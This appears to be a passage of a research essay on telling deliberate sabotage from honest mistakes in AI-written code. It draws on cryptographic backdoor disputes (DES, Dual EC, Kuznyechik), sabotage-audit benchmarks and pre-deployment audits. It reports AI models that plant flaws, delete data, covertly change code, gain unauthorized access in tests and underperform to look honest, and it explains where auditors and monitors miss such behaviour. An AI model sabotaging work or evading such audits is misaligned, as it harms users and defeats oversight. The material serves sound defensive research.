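The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when a finding only had to belong to the right category, such as security or error handling. This rule gives credit for reporting a missing limit on login attempts even if the security assumption on the reference list is the use of MD5. When the finding had to name the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. GPT-4o scored higher on both measures, but it had drafted the reference list. The stricter score is approximate because a program was used to check whether two descriptions meant the same decision, and its results matched human judgment on 24 of 30 test pairs.

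The benchmark is of little use for studying password code, since only five of its 676 assumptions concern security. The tool also sometimes reported security choices that the code didn't contain. In one case it listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens, although the code set no expiry. Extracting decisions from comments and documentation strings alone worked even less well. It scored 0.079 when the decision had to match, and it found none of the security assumptions even under the lenient rule.

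Each record the tool produces has a rationale field, described as why the model made the choice. The model that fills in this field has only the prompt and the finished code to go on, so the rationale is another explanation after the fact, and none of the scores measure whether it is correct. Wu leaves the question of why a model makes a particular assumption to research on the inner workings of networks. The tool can list a 100,000 that a reviewer hadn't noticed, with 600,000 as an alternative, but it can't show whether the model chose 100,000 for a purpose.

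### Recording the choice in advance

Choices that a requirement leaves open are easy to miss once the code is written. Mitsui built 40 small Python tasks, each with one such choice, and wrote two reference programs per task, meant to differ only in that choice. Three models each wrote five sets of tests per task, 600 in all. In 42.7% of the sets (31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model), no test distinguished the two programs, so code that passed could contain either choice.

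Reviews of finished work did poorly too. A model checked the specification, tests and code for ten of the tasks, three times each, for places where the code might depart from what the user intended. It named the open choice in 4 of 30 reviews, and in all 30 when it reviewed the requirement instead. However, it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that choice, so a person would have had to sort through many others.

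Mitsui's remedy is a record called a decision pin, which a developer makes before the model writes the real code. The procedure has six steps:

1. A model reads the requirement and lists the points it leaves open.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that differ only in that point and proposes an input. The computer runs both programs on it and rejects the input if the results agree.
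3. The computer checks whether an earlier pin already settles the point.
4. If none does, a person looks at the input and the two results and picks one.
5. The computer stores the name of the point, the input and the chosen result as a pin.
6. Once the real program exists, the computer runs it on the same input and compares the results.

One task asks for the volume of a sphere and doesn't mention negative radii. Testing a radius of 3.5 doesn't show how a program interprets the task, because every reasonable program gives the same answer. A radius of −2 separates two readings, since one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. The second step creates this disagreement deliberately, because repeated samples from a model may never disagree if it has converged on a single reading (semantic collapse).

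Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, found an input that separated the two reference programs for 37 of the 40 tasks. The resulting pins captured the intended choice in 34 tasks for Sonnet and 36 for GPT-5.5. Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 programs that the models had written freely, and compared the results with those from the benchmark's own test inputs. The classifications agreed on 96% of the programs for one model and 97% for the other. This agreement measures how consistent two single-input tests are, but both can be wrong about the same program.

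That happened in four of the 24 disagreements, where the programs had no code for handling negative inputs. They crashed on the pin's input, and because the comparison treated every error alike, the pin classified them as programs that reject negative numbers on purpose. On the benchmark's input they happened to return 0, so the benchmark put them in the opposite group. Even a good pin tests only what the code does, which can be the same whether the behavior is accidental or deliberate.

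### Pinning a threshold

Suppose a developer asks for a function that rejects oversized uploads but doesn't give a limit. A model using Mitsui's procedure would name the maximum size as an open point and might write one program with a limit of 5,000,000 bytes and another with 10,000,000. The table also includes 5,242,880 bytes, because some programmers mean that number when they write "5 MB".

| Size of the upload in bytes | Limit of 5,000,000 | Limit of 5,242,880 | Limit of 10,000,000 |
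|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 5,100,000 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 7,000,000 | rejected | rejected | accepted |

A 1,000,000-byte file doesn't separate any of the limits, although it is a natural example to test. A 7,000,000-byte file separates the model's two programs. If the developer decides that the function should reject this file, the pin rules out the 10,000,000-byte limit. The pin still allows the 5,242,880-byte limit, and it would also pass a function that rejects every upload.

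To fix a threshold exactly, you need two tests, one on each side of it. Here, the function must accept a file of 5,000,000 bytes and reject one of 5,000,001. These tests also settle whether a file exactly at the limit is allowed. They assume that the function has a single cut-off, and they must distinguish a proper rejection from a crash.

Other constants need different inputs. A simulated server that answers after 45 seconds distinguishes a 30-second timeout from a 60-second one. For the password function, any password with a fixed salt will work, but a test that pins the digest for 600,000 iterations would also fail at 700,000. If the developer only wants a minimum, a test that checks that the count passed to `pbkdf2_hmac` is at least 600,000 would be better.

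### From a pin to a reason

Developers can also give the pins to the model as instructions. When Mitsui did this for 21 combinations of task and model where the model would otherwise have chosen differently, all 210 programs gave the pinned result on the pinned input, partly because the instructions included that result. On other inputs, pins did no better than a written rule that stated which cases it covered.

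Two vague rules in Mitsui's collection conflicted. One required an error for invalid input, and the other required the model to preserve the type of a number. With the second rule alone, a function for octagonal numbers returned 29.75 for an input of 3.5. With all twelve rules, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and reported an error. Neither model found the conflict in five attempts at comparing the rules, but running the stored input revealed it immediately. A project could have the same problem if one rule requires fast logins and another requires passwords to be hard to crack.

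Mitsui's tasks were short functions with one injected choice each, and the study didn't measure how much time people would spend on pins. They could spend a lot, because only 37% to 40% of the points that survived the second step concerned the injected choice. It would be sensible to pin only the few constants where a bad value does real harm.

A pin contains no reason for the decision. Software architects have long written their reasons in architectural decision records, short documents that set out a decision, its alternatives and its consequences. For the password function, a developer could write that the count must be at least 600,000 because OWASP recommends it, that a slower login is acceptable, and that someone should review the number each year. If a model given this record then writes 100,000, it has departed from a stated decision, and convention is a less likely explanation than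 it would be without the record. The model could still have overlooked the instruction or misread its scope, so the reviewer should run the task again before suspecting sabotage. A saboteur could also follow the record exactly and weaken a constant that nobody had written down.

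## Disputed constants in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued since the 1970s about whether cipher designers chose certain constants for a hidden purpose. Ciphers depend on tables and numbers that look arbitrary to their users, and a designer who picks weak ones on purpose may be able to read other people's messages. The designers in these disputes were all human, so the cases show how to reason about a suspicious constant but not how language models behave.

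### The DES tables

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES encrypts each 64-bit block in 16 rounds, and every round uses eight fixed lookup tables, called S-boxes, to replace six-bit inputs with four-bit outputs. IBM designed the cipher with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The standard included the tables but didn't explain how IBM had chosen them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

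Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gave the explanation. Coppersmith had helped design the tables and wrote that they protect against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM's team knew by 1974 and other researchers published around 1990. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in known bits. DES mixes in the key k by exclusive-or (⊕), so the key drops out of the difference between two inputs a and b:

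(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore doesn't need the key to know which difference enters a table. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can follow a likely pattern of differences through the rounds and work out bits of the key.

The best pattern for an attacker sends a difference into three neighbouring tables in every second round. IBM arranged the tables so that the pattern survives each of those rounds with a probability of at most 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 0.43%. An attack has to cover 12 rounds, and the difference enters the tables in six of them, so the pattern survives them all with a probability of at most about 0.0043^6, or 2^-47. In line with this, the attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published needs about 2^47 messages (some 160 trillion), all encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key.

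Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the tables against his criteria, and outsiders had already worked out several of the criteria by 1976. The tables resist differential cryptanalysis much better than random ones would, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. They do less well against linear cryptanalysis, a later attack, and Coppersmith did not recall the team using the stricter rule that would have helped. We would expect this if the designers were defending against the attacks they knew.

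The criteria for DES's tables were meant to protect the cipher, but IBM kept them secret after talks with the NSA because they would have revealed a technique for attacking many other ciphers. A history quoted in the encyclopedia article says that the NSA helped strengthen the tables but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, a publicly known length that weakened DES by making it 256 times faster to try every key than with 64 bits.

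### A point without a derivation

Dual EC is a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST proposed in 2006. Programs use such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the output can reproduce the keys. Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) that solve an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime number. Adding two points gives another point, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. Multiplication is easy, but on curves of the size Dual EC uses, there is no publicly known practical way to recover the number from the original point and the result.

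The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write φ for the function that takes a point's x-coordinate, and s for the generator's secret state. Each step computes

r = φ(sP), output = φ(rQ) without its top 16 bits, next state = φ(rP)

The standard did not explain where Q came from. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a talk at a 2007 conference, showed what someone could do who knew a number e for which eQ = P. The attacker takes one block of output and tries all 2^16 possibilities for the missing bits. About half of them belong to points on the curve, and one of those points is rQ. Multiplying it by e gives

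e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

and the x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the right candidate.

For these trials, Shumow and Ferguson replaced Q with a point they had made by multiplying P by a random number d, which let them calculate e. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. A suitable e exists for every possible Q, and the important question is whether anyone knows it.

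Examining Q cannot show whether its designer knows e. If a designer picks d at random, dP is equally likely to be any point on the curve (apart from the zero point), just like an honestly random Q, so the likelihood ratio for the point itself is exactly 1. A published derivation could have helped. For example, if the designer had computed Q from a known text with a hash function, they would have had no practical way to find e. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each generator, or cutting off many more bits of the output.

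Opinion later shifted because of evidence from outside the mathematics. In September 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) discussed the allegation that the agency had planted a back door. It also reported that the security company RSA was warning developers not to use the generator, which was the default in one of its products. *Dual EC* (2015), a history by Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Ruben Niederhagen, describes the NSA's control over the standards process and how the generator avoided changes that would have destroyed the back door. People had also raised the problem in a standards meeting, according to slides quoted in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. This evidence about the process makes a back door likely, even though the point Q looks no different from one chosen without a back door.

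### Nothing up my sleeve

Designers often try to prevent such suspicion with a "nothing up my sleeve" number, a constant from a familiar source such as the digits of π. Those digits are fixed, so the designer can't have adjusted them to create a weakness.

However, the designer did choose π. The digits of e or √2 would have looked just as innocent, and the designer also decides where to start, how to turn the digits into bits and which hash function to apply. Suppose that N different results would all have seemed acceptable, and that each independently has a probability ε of containing a weakness that only the designer knows about. As *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) explains, the chance that at least one of them is weak is

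1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε

where the approximation holds when Nε is small. In an invented example, the designer has 10 sources, 5 starting points, 10 hash functions, 8 encodings and 5 rules for skipping unsuitable values. That makes 20,000 combinations. If one result in 10,000 is weak, the designer has an 86% chance of finding a weak one that looks innocent. With only five acceptable results, the chance is 0.05%. Using π is therefore reassuring only if the designer had few alternatives.

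*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) examines how a saboteur could exploit this freedom. It assumes that an attacker knows a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants a standards body to adopt one of them. How hard it is to find a suitable curve depends heavily on what the public will accept. The team's short summary, which has the same title, reports that the manipulation works even under the rules for the Brainpool curves, the most restrictive in any existing standard. The work is known as BADA55, the researchers' name for their team. It shows how a dishonest designer could exploit such rules, but is not evidence that Brainpool's designers did so.

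### The table in Streebog and Kuznyechik

Two Russian standards, the hash function Streebog (2012) and the block cipher Kuznyechik (2015), use the same S-box, a rearrangement of the 256 possible values of a byte. The standards print it without saying how the designers made it. Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a short formula that produces all 256 entries.

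The formula uses a special arithmetic on bytes, called a finite field, in which every byte except 0 is a power of one byte α. It splits the exponent into two parts, i and j, and handles them separately:

T(α^(i + 17j)) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ (α^17)^s(j)

Here T is the table, κ is a simple function that turns four bits into a byte, and s reorders the numbers 0 to 14. The formula holds when i is between 1 and 16, and two similar rules cover the remaining bytes. Perrin calls such tables TKlogs and counts them by multiplying the number of options for each part.

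| Part of the formula | Options |
|---|---|
| Polynomial that defines the arithmetic | 16 = 2^4 |
| Linear part of κ | 2^30.3 |
| Constant in κ | 2^8 |
| Order s | 15! ≈ 2^40.3 |
| All combinations | 2^82.6 |

There are 256! ≈ 2^1684 ways to arrange 256 values, and about 2^82.6 of them are TKlogs. A random table is therefore a TKlog with a probability of about 2^-1601. *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness* (Perrin and Bonnetain, 2019) compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

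Perrin defined the family after studying the table, which could make the calculation circular, because every table has some property that almost no other table shares. *ISO Update* (Perrin, 2020) gives an extreme example, which is to count the entries a table shares with the suspected one. Only the suspected table matches in all 256 places, but the same would be true of any table chosen for the comparison, so the tiny probability of a full match means nothing.

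Program length avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to TKlogs. Perrin (2019), in *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, reports that a program of 78 bytes, or 624 bits, can compute the table on an ordinary processor. Fewer than 2^625 programs are that short, so the probability that a random one of the 2^1684 tables has such a program is at most 2^-1059. Even if Perrin had picked the best result from a million programming languages, this limit would rise only to about 2^-1039.

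### The designers' account

In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) give the designers' account of the table's origin. They say it came from a pseudorandom search in 2007 for five properties, including resistance to differential and linear attacks, and that "no secret structure was enforced". They add that any table can be represented in many ways, and that years of study had revealed no weakness in this one.

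If the account is right, the table should be compared with random tables that pass the same tests. According to the figures in Perrin's slides, about one random table in 2^80.6 resists differential attacks as well as this one, and one in 2^34.4 does as well against linear attacks. If the two properties are independent, one in 2^115 has both. Even if every TKlog passed both tests, a random table that passed them would be a TKlog with a probability of only about 2^-1601 × 2^115 = 2^-1486, so the search criteria don't explain the formula.

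According to Perrin, the designers said privately that they had generated candidate tables with a standard shuffling method. But a computer that shuffled and tested a billion tables per second would need, on average, more than 50 million years to find one that resists differential attacks as well as theirs does. A search that improves a table step by step could be much faster, but that is not the method they described.

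The designers also argued that structure is normal, because about 2^1488 tables have at least one of the structures in the research literature, a number they said "is approaching" the total of 2^1684. Although the exponents are fairly close, a random table would have one of those structures with a probability of about 2^-196.

In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin describes an October 2019 meeting with the alleged designer, who repeated that the table was random and said the program that generated it was lost.

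It is still unclear why the designers would have wanted the structure. Perrin found no attack that uses it. It could have an innocent purpose, since a related formula allows a circuit that is 2.5 times smaller and eight times faster. But the table also has half of what one known kind of back door requires, and in Streebog it interacts with another component in ways that Perrin does not fully understand. The probability of 2^-1601 nearly rules out a random table, but it does not help distinguish a hostile purpose from a harmless one. A secret purpose can also be protective, as it was in DES.

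Perrin advises against using either algorithm until the designers explain their process, whatever their motive was. The designers of AES, the successor to DES, published their goals and their reasons for choosing its S-box. They also noted that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the S-box with another.

### Counting the options in generated code

Like the cryptographers, a reviewer of AI-written code can count the defensible values the model could have used, work out how often the suspicious property would occur among them by chance, and ask for a derivation fixed before the result was known, such as a recorded decision.

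The procedure works well for random seeds. Suppose an agent tests a useless training method, and each seed has a 5% chance of making the method look significantly better. If the agent tries 20 seeds and reports the best result, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Fixing one seed in advance keeps that chance at 5%. The session log may show how many seeds the agent tried, which is the exponent in this calculation.

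A familiar number is much less reassuring in a password-hashing function than in an elliptic curve. A nothing-up-my-sleeve number offers protection because weak values are supposed to be rare and hard to recognize. But every low iteration count is weak, and several are familiar, so a saboteur could choose one that looks acceptable, such as 100,000.

Most software constants also lack an exact null distribution (the probability of each value if nobody chose it for a purpose). A random 8-bit S-box is equally likely to be any of 256! permutations, but no similar rule exists for timeouts or iteration counts. The closest substitute is the distribution of values the model produces when given the same request many times.

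Treating a model's habits as random draws would produce false alarms. If a project contains 50 seeds, the chance that all of them would be 42 if drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 is 10^-100. But models strongly favour 42, so the repetition can be explained without a hidden purpose. The Russian table was different because its designers had said it was random, and the calculation contradicted that claim. A similar calculation is useful for generated code when a comment or the model's explanation describes a value as random.

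Reviewers also have to account for their own freedom to choose which properties count as suspicious. Someone who checks 200 constants for 50 suspicious properties makes 10,000 comparisons. If each property occurs by chance once in a thousand times, about ten constants will look suspicious in ordinary code. Deciding what to look for before reading the code reduces this problem.

A reviewer may learn nothing from the value of a secret key or a random-looking lookup table, as with the point Q. The safest response is to replace the value. A program can generate a new key when the software is installed, and a published script can rebuild a lookup table from a seed that the user supplies. Either way, the model that wrote the code never controls the value.

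## Audits of code with planted flaws

Nobody outside the design team knows for certain how the Russian S-box was designed, so the dispute over its purpose remains unsettled. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in code, giving it to auditors, and comparing each auditor's verdict with what they know about the code.

### Nine codebases with known flaws

ASMR-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether auditors can recognize sabotage in machine-learning research. It draws on nine existing codebases. For each, it includes an honest version, which reproduces a key finding of the accompanying paper, and one or two altered versions, whose flaws change that finding.

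In each audit, the auditor gets a paper and a codebase that has a 50% chance of having been altered. The auditor estimates the probability that the code contains sabotage, and lists five proposed fixes in order.

The language models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 served as auditors, though all three now have successors. The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. They could use language models and also received a finished audit by GPT-5.2. They found the time short and relied heavily on the models to understand the code, so their results reflect the combined work of people and models.

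The last two columns of the table give the share of altered codebases in which the auditor's fixes located the flaw.

| Auditor | AUROC | Located by the first fix | Located by one of five fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, able to run experiments | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

Gemini was the best of the auditors, and it still missed the flaw in almost half of the altered codebases.

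### How to read the AUROC

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, pick a credence above which an audit counts as an alarm, and plot the share of altered codebases that set off the alarm against the share of honest ones that do. Then repeat this for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals

AUROC = P(c_A > c_H) + ½ × P(c_A = c_H)

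where c_A is the auditor's credence for a random altered codebase and c_H is the credence for a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an auditor who always rates altered code as more suspicious than honest code gets 1.

Suppose an auditor gives three altered codebases credences of 90, 60 and 40%, and three honest ones 70, 50 and 30%. The altered codebase has the higher credence in six of the nine possible pairings with an honest one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

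AUROC depends only on the order of the credences, so an auditor who suspects every codebase can still score well by giving the altered ones higher credences. Pooling credences from people with different standards can lower the score even when each person ranks the codebases correctly. Suppose one person gives 90% to an altered codebase and 70% to an honest one, and another gives 50% and 30%. Each has ranked their own pair correctly, but their pooled score is only 0.75 because the honest codebase at 70% ranks above the altered one at 50%. The human auditors in ASMR-Bench differed in this way, which lowered their AUROC.

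An AUROC can be converted into a rough likelihood ratio. If an auditor's credences for altered and honest code follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 and a threshold halfway between the two averages flags about 70% of the altered codebases and 30% of the honest ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Raising the threshold until the auditor flags only 5% of honest codebases increases the ratio to about 5.5, but the auditor then flags only 27% of the altered ones.

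### Formal errors and poor values

The planted flaws are either logic flaws, which are formal errors in code or mathematics, or design flaws, which are poor choices of hyperparameters, prompts or data. Auditors were noticeably better at fixing the logic flaws. Gemini's five fixes included the right one for nearly every logic flaw, but every auditor failed more than 80% of the time on four of the design flaws.

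Most of the constants a reviewer worries about would count as matters of design. A formal error usually conflicts with something the auditor can see, such as a formula in the paper. But a poor learning rate is valid code, so to spot it the auditor has to know or find out how another rate would have performed.

Real research code also contains bugs and questionable choices that its programmers made innocently. These oddities raised the auditors' credence that honest code contained a planted flaw, and they took up places in the auditors' lists of fixes. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors gave most codebases a credence above 50%. Gemini often went above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to stay closer to the middle. Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, tending to regard oddities as reasonable decisions. Most of its credences were below 50%, even when one of its fixes was correct.

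An auditor can find a flaw and still misjudge the intent behind it. One of the benchmark's creators said that finding suspicious things was often easy, and that the hard part was telling whether they were intentional or honest mistakes.

Opus 4.6 and Gemini also planted flaws. The flaws from Opus 4.6 were about as hard to tell from honest work as those planted by humans (best AUROC 0.80), but easier to locate. The best auditor found 68% of them with its first fix and 73% with five.

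Nine codebases are too few for precise rates. The people who planted the flaws could also rerun an experiment until a flaw had the effect they wanted, which a model working under observation would have much less freedom to do. On the other hand, the auditors could compare the code with a published paper and knew that half the codebases were altered, advantages that a reviewer of ordinary AI-written code doesn't have.

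### People overseeing a coding agent

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong with a value before they can judge why it is there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

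A low iteration count behaves like a silent defect, because the program runs, users can log in and the usual tests pass.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. Approval from such reviewers is weak evidence that code is sound, because they let through 61% of the silent defects. Even if they approved all correct code, their approval would cut the odds of a defect by less than half.

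Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the failures came from not checking at all. But in 23 tasks they only added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though they misread it in five of those. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test one requirement, tested it, and saw the code fail. For a password-hashing function, running it to see that a digest comes out would be a generic check, while comparing its iteration count with current advice would be a relevant one.

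The participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better, but didn't check more often. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

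A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The group with the correct task in between had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The overall fix rate also depends heavily on the defects they chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

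Nobody in this study had to judge intent, and the defects were not meant to look like the work of a hostile model. People can miss deliberate sabotage too. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with a sabotaging AI agent, and most failed to detect the sabotage.

### A test with open saboteurs

Auditors can also examine the model instead of the code it writes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model would expose a model that sabotages the company's work. They trained three saboteurs to do things such as delete data, break code and give unhelpful answers, and included two benign models for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they did.

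An automated agent put each model through about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor who did not know which models were which then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

The automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged individual conversations that incriminated the other two, but those flags got lost in a summary of thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found those two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

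The audit's main limit, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, is that it covers only overt sabotage. A model that underperforms in ways that look like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks. The researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

In the audit, a model graded the answers for clear signs of sabotage, such as a stated intention or destruction that no mistake could explain, and found none in the benign models' work. Such a sign therefore has a very high likelihood ratio. The grader did find subtle flaws in the benign models' work that could indicate sabotage, so these flaws are weaker evidence. A poorly chosen constant is a subtle flaw, and one low iteration count proves little. But if a model's counts were consistently lower for one organization than for others across hundreds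 of similar tasks, the pattern would be hard to attribute to isolated mistakes.

### One sabotaged value in a thousand

Half the audited codebases in ASMR-Bench contained sabotage. The share in ordinary work is surely far smaller, so equally strong evidence leaves sabotage less likely there. Suppose one value in 1,000 is sabotaged and a reviewer finds evidence five times as likely under sabotage as in ordinary work, about as strong as an alarm from Gemini at the strict threshold. The probability that the value is sabotaged is then about 0.5%.

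Out of 100,000 values, 100 are sabotaged. If the evidence turns up for half of these and for a tenth of the rest, it turns up for 50 sabotaged values and 9,990 ordinary ones. The probability that a value with this evidence is sabotaged is then

50 / (50 + 9,990) ≈ 0.5%

The evidence raises the odds of sabotage fivefold, from a prior of 1:999 to 5:999. An innocent explanation is still about 200 times as likely as sabotage.

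Several independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one, because their ratios multiply. The table shows the probability of sabotage after one to five pieces, each with a ratio of 5, for three priors. A prior of 1 in 10 might be reasonable if investigators had already proved that the same model sabotaged other parts of the project.

| Independent pieces of evidence | Combined ratio | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 10 |
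|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.02% | 2.4% | 74% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.6% | 38% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3% | 76% | 99.7% |

A naturalness score, a set of repeated samples and a search of the training data all depend largely on how common a value is in similar code, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. For example, a count of 87,000 has high surprisal because few programmers use it. For the same reason, the model rarely writes it again, and a search finds few or no matching documents.

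For two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ that may be related, the correct ratio is

[P(E₁ | sabotage) / P(E₁ | ordinary work)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, sabotage) / P(E₂ | E₁, ordinary work)]

The second fraction measures how surprising E₂ still is once E₁ is known. In an invented example, high surprisal has a ratio of 5. Among values with high surprisal, repeated samples fail to reproduce the value in 90% of sabotaged cases and 80% of ordinary ones, which multiplies the ratio by only 1.125. If a search then fails in 95% of the remaining sabotaged cases and 90% of the remaining ordinary ones, the ratio is multiplied by about 1.06. The combined ratio is 5.9 instead of 125, and with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of sabotage is 0.6% instead of 11%.

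Auditors learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on how common a value is. For example, a session log may contradict the comment beside the value, or the model may write a lower count only when the request implies that nobody will check the code.

Screening for very rare events can work if those events leave distinctive traces. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

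There was one incident in about 120 million transcripts. The initial scan raised the concentration about 52-fold, to one in 2.3 million, and the review had to find the incidents among the transcripts that remained. This was possible because breaking into a real system leaves a record that ordinary work almost never produces, whereas a conventional-looking constant leaves no such record.

### What developers say about the prior

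The figure of one in 1,000 is invented. The closest thing to a published prior is developers' verbal descriptions of the risk from their own models. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible". It gave several reasons to think that a model trained by the company's current methods was unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently. Earlier models had shown no clear warning signs in wide use, most training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power, and researchers who tried to train models with hidden goals had found it difficult.

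In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the report's overall conclusion. But it noted that Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave for the misbehavior to count as evidence of dangerous goals. It added that it would have been less confident if the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

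Anthropic's assessment became less favourable over the year. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it said that severe and widespread misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. Outside scrutiny of that edition was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR and call relatively lightweight, was based only on the report. In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

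None of this can be converted into a rate per constant. The ratings concern catastrophes, and a model could weaken a password function without causing one. They also cover how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent the harm, which is separate from how often a model attempts it.

Simulations can be used to measure how often models misbehave, but the rates depend on how the simulation is set up. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind built Gram, a system that tests whether coding and research agents commit sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of the simulated runs. In many of these cases the model was overeager, playing a role too enthusiastically or pursuing its goal too hard. When the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, the rate usually fell to nearly zero. Neither 3% nor zero is the right prior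 for ordinary work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations from 2026 in which leading models covertly changed code.

With so little information for choosing a prior, a reviewer should repeat the calculation with several. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 leaves sabotage unlikely whether the prior is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the choice makes no practical difference. Five independent pieces of that strength raise the probability of sabotage to 76% with the first prior but only 3% with the second.

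### Repairing the harm without knowing the cause

Because evidence of intent is so weak, some reviewers may prefer to ignore intent and check whether each value changes the result. They would replace or justify the values that do, and wouldn't need to know where the others came from.

A reviewer can answer that question with a sensitivity check, which involves listing the values a competent programmer could reasonably have used, running the program with each, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The accuracies below are invented for a study whose conclusion is that a new training method beats an old one.

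| Learning rate | Old method | New method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 71% | 74% | New |
| 0.003 | 75% | 78% | New |
| 0.01 | 76% | 79% | New |
| 0.03 | 74% | 62% | Old |

If the study used 0.003, the reviewer need not worry about the learning rate, since the new method also wins at the values on either side. If it used 0.03 and reported that the new method had failed, the conclusion depends on the learning rate. The study should then report the other rows too, whether the 0.03 came from habit, a mistake or sabotage. Each row needs several runs with different seeds, because chance alone can produce a gap of three points.

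Most odd values would probably pass a check of whether they change the conclusion. ASMR-Bench reports that most ideas for planted flaws failed at first, because changing a single prompt, learning rate or data mix usually shifted the numbers a little and left the conclusion intact.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of constants. Trying two alternatives for each of 12 constants, one at a time, takes 25 runs including the original. Trying every combination takes 3^12, or 531,441 runs. Some consequences also don't appear in any run. The password function works equally well with either count, so the reviewer has to calculate how much the lower one helps an attacker.

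Anthropic took a similar approach to consequences in its February report. It defined sabotage to include tampering that inadvertently raises the risk of a catastrophe, and it listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations alongside the pursuit of dangerous goals. This definition is broader than usual, but it makes sense for a company that wants to prevent the harm in either case.

### Why the cause may still matter

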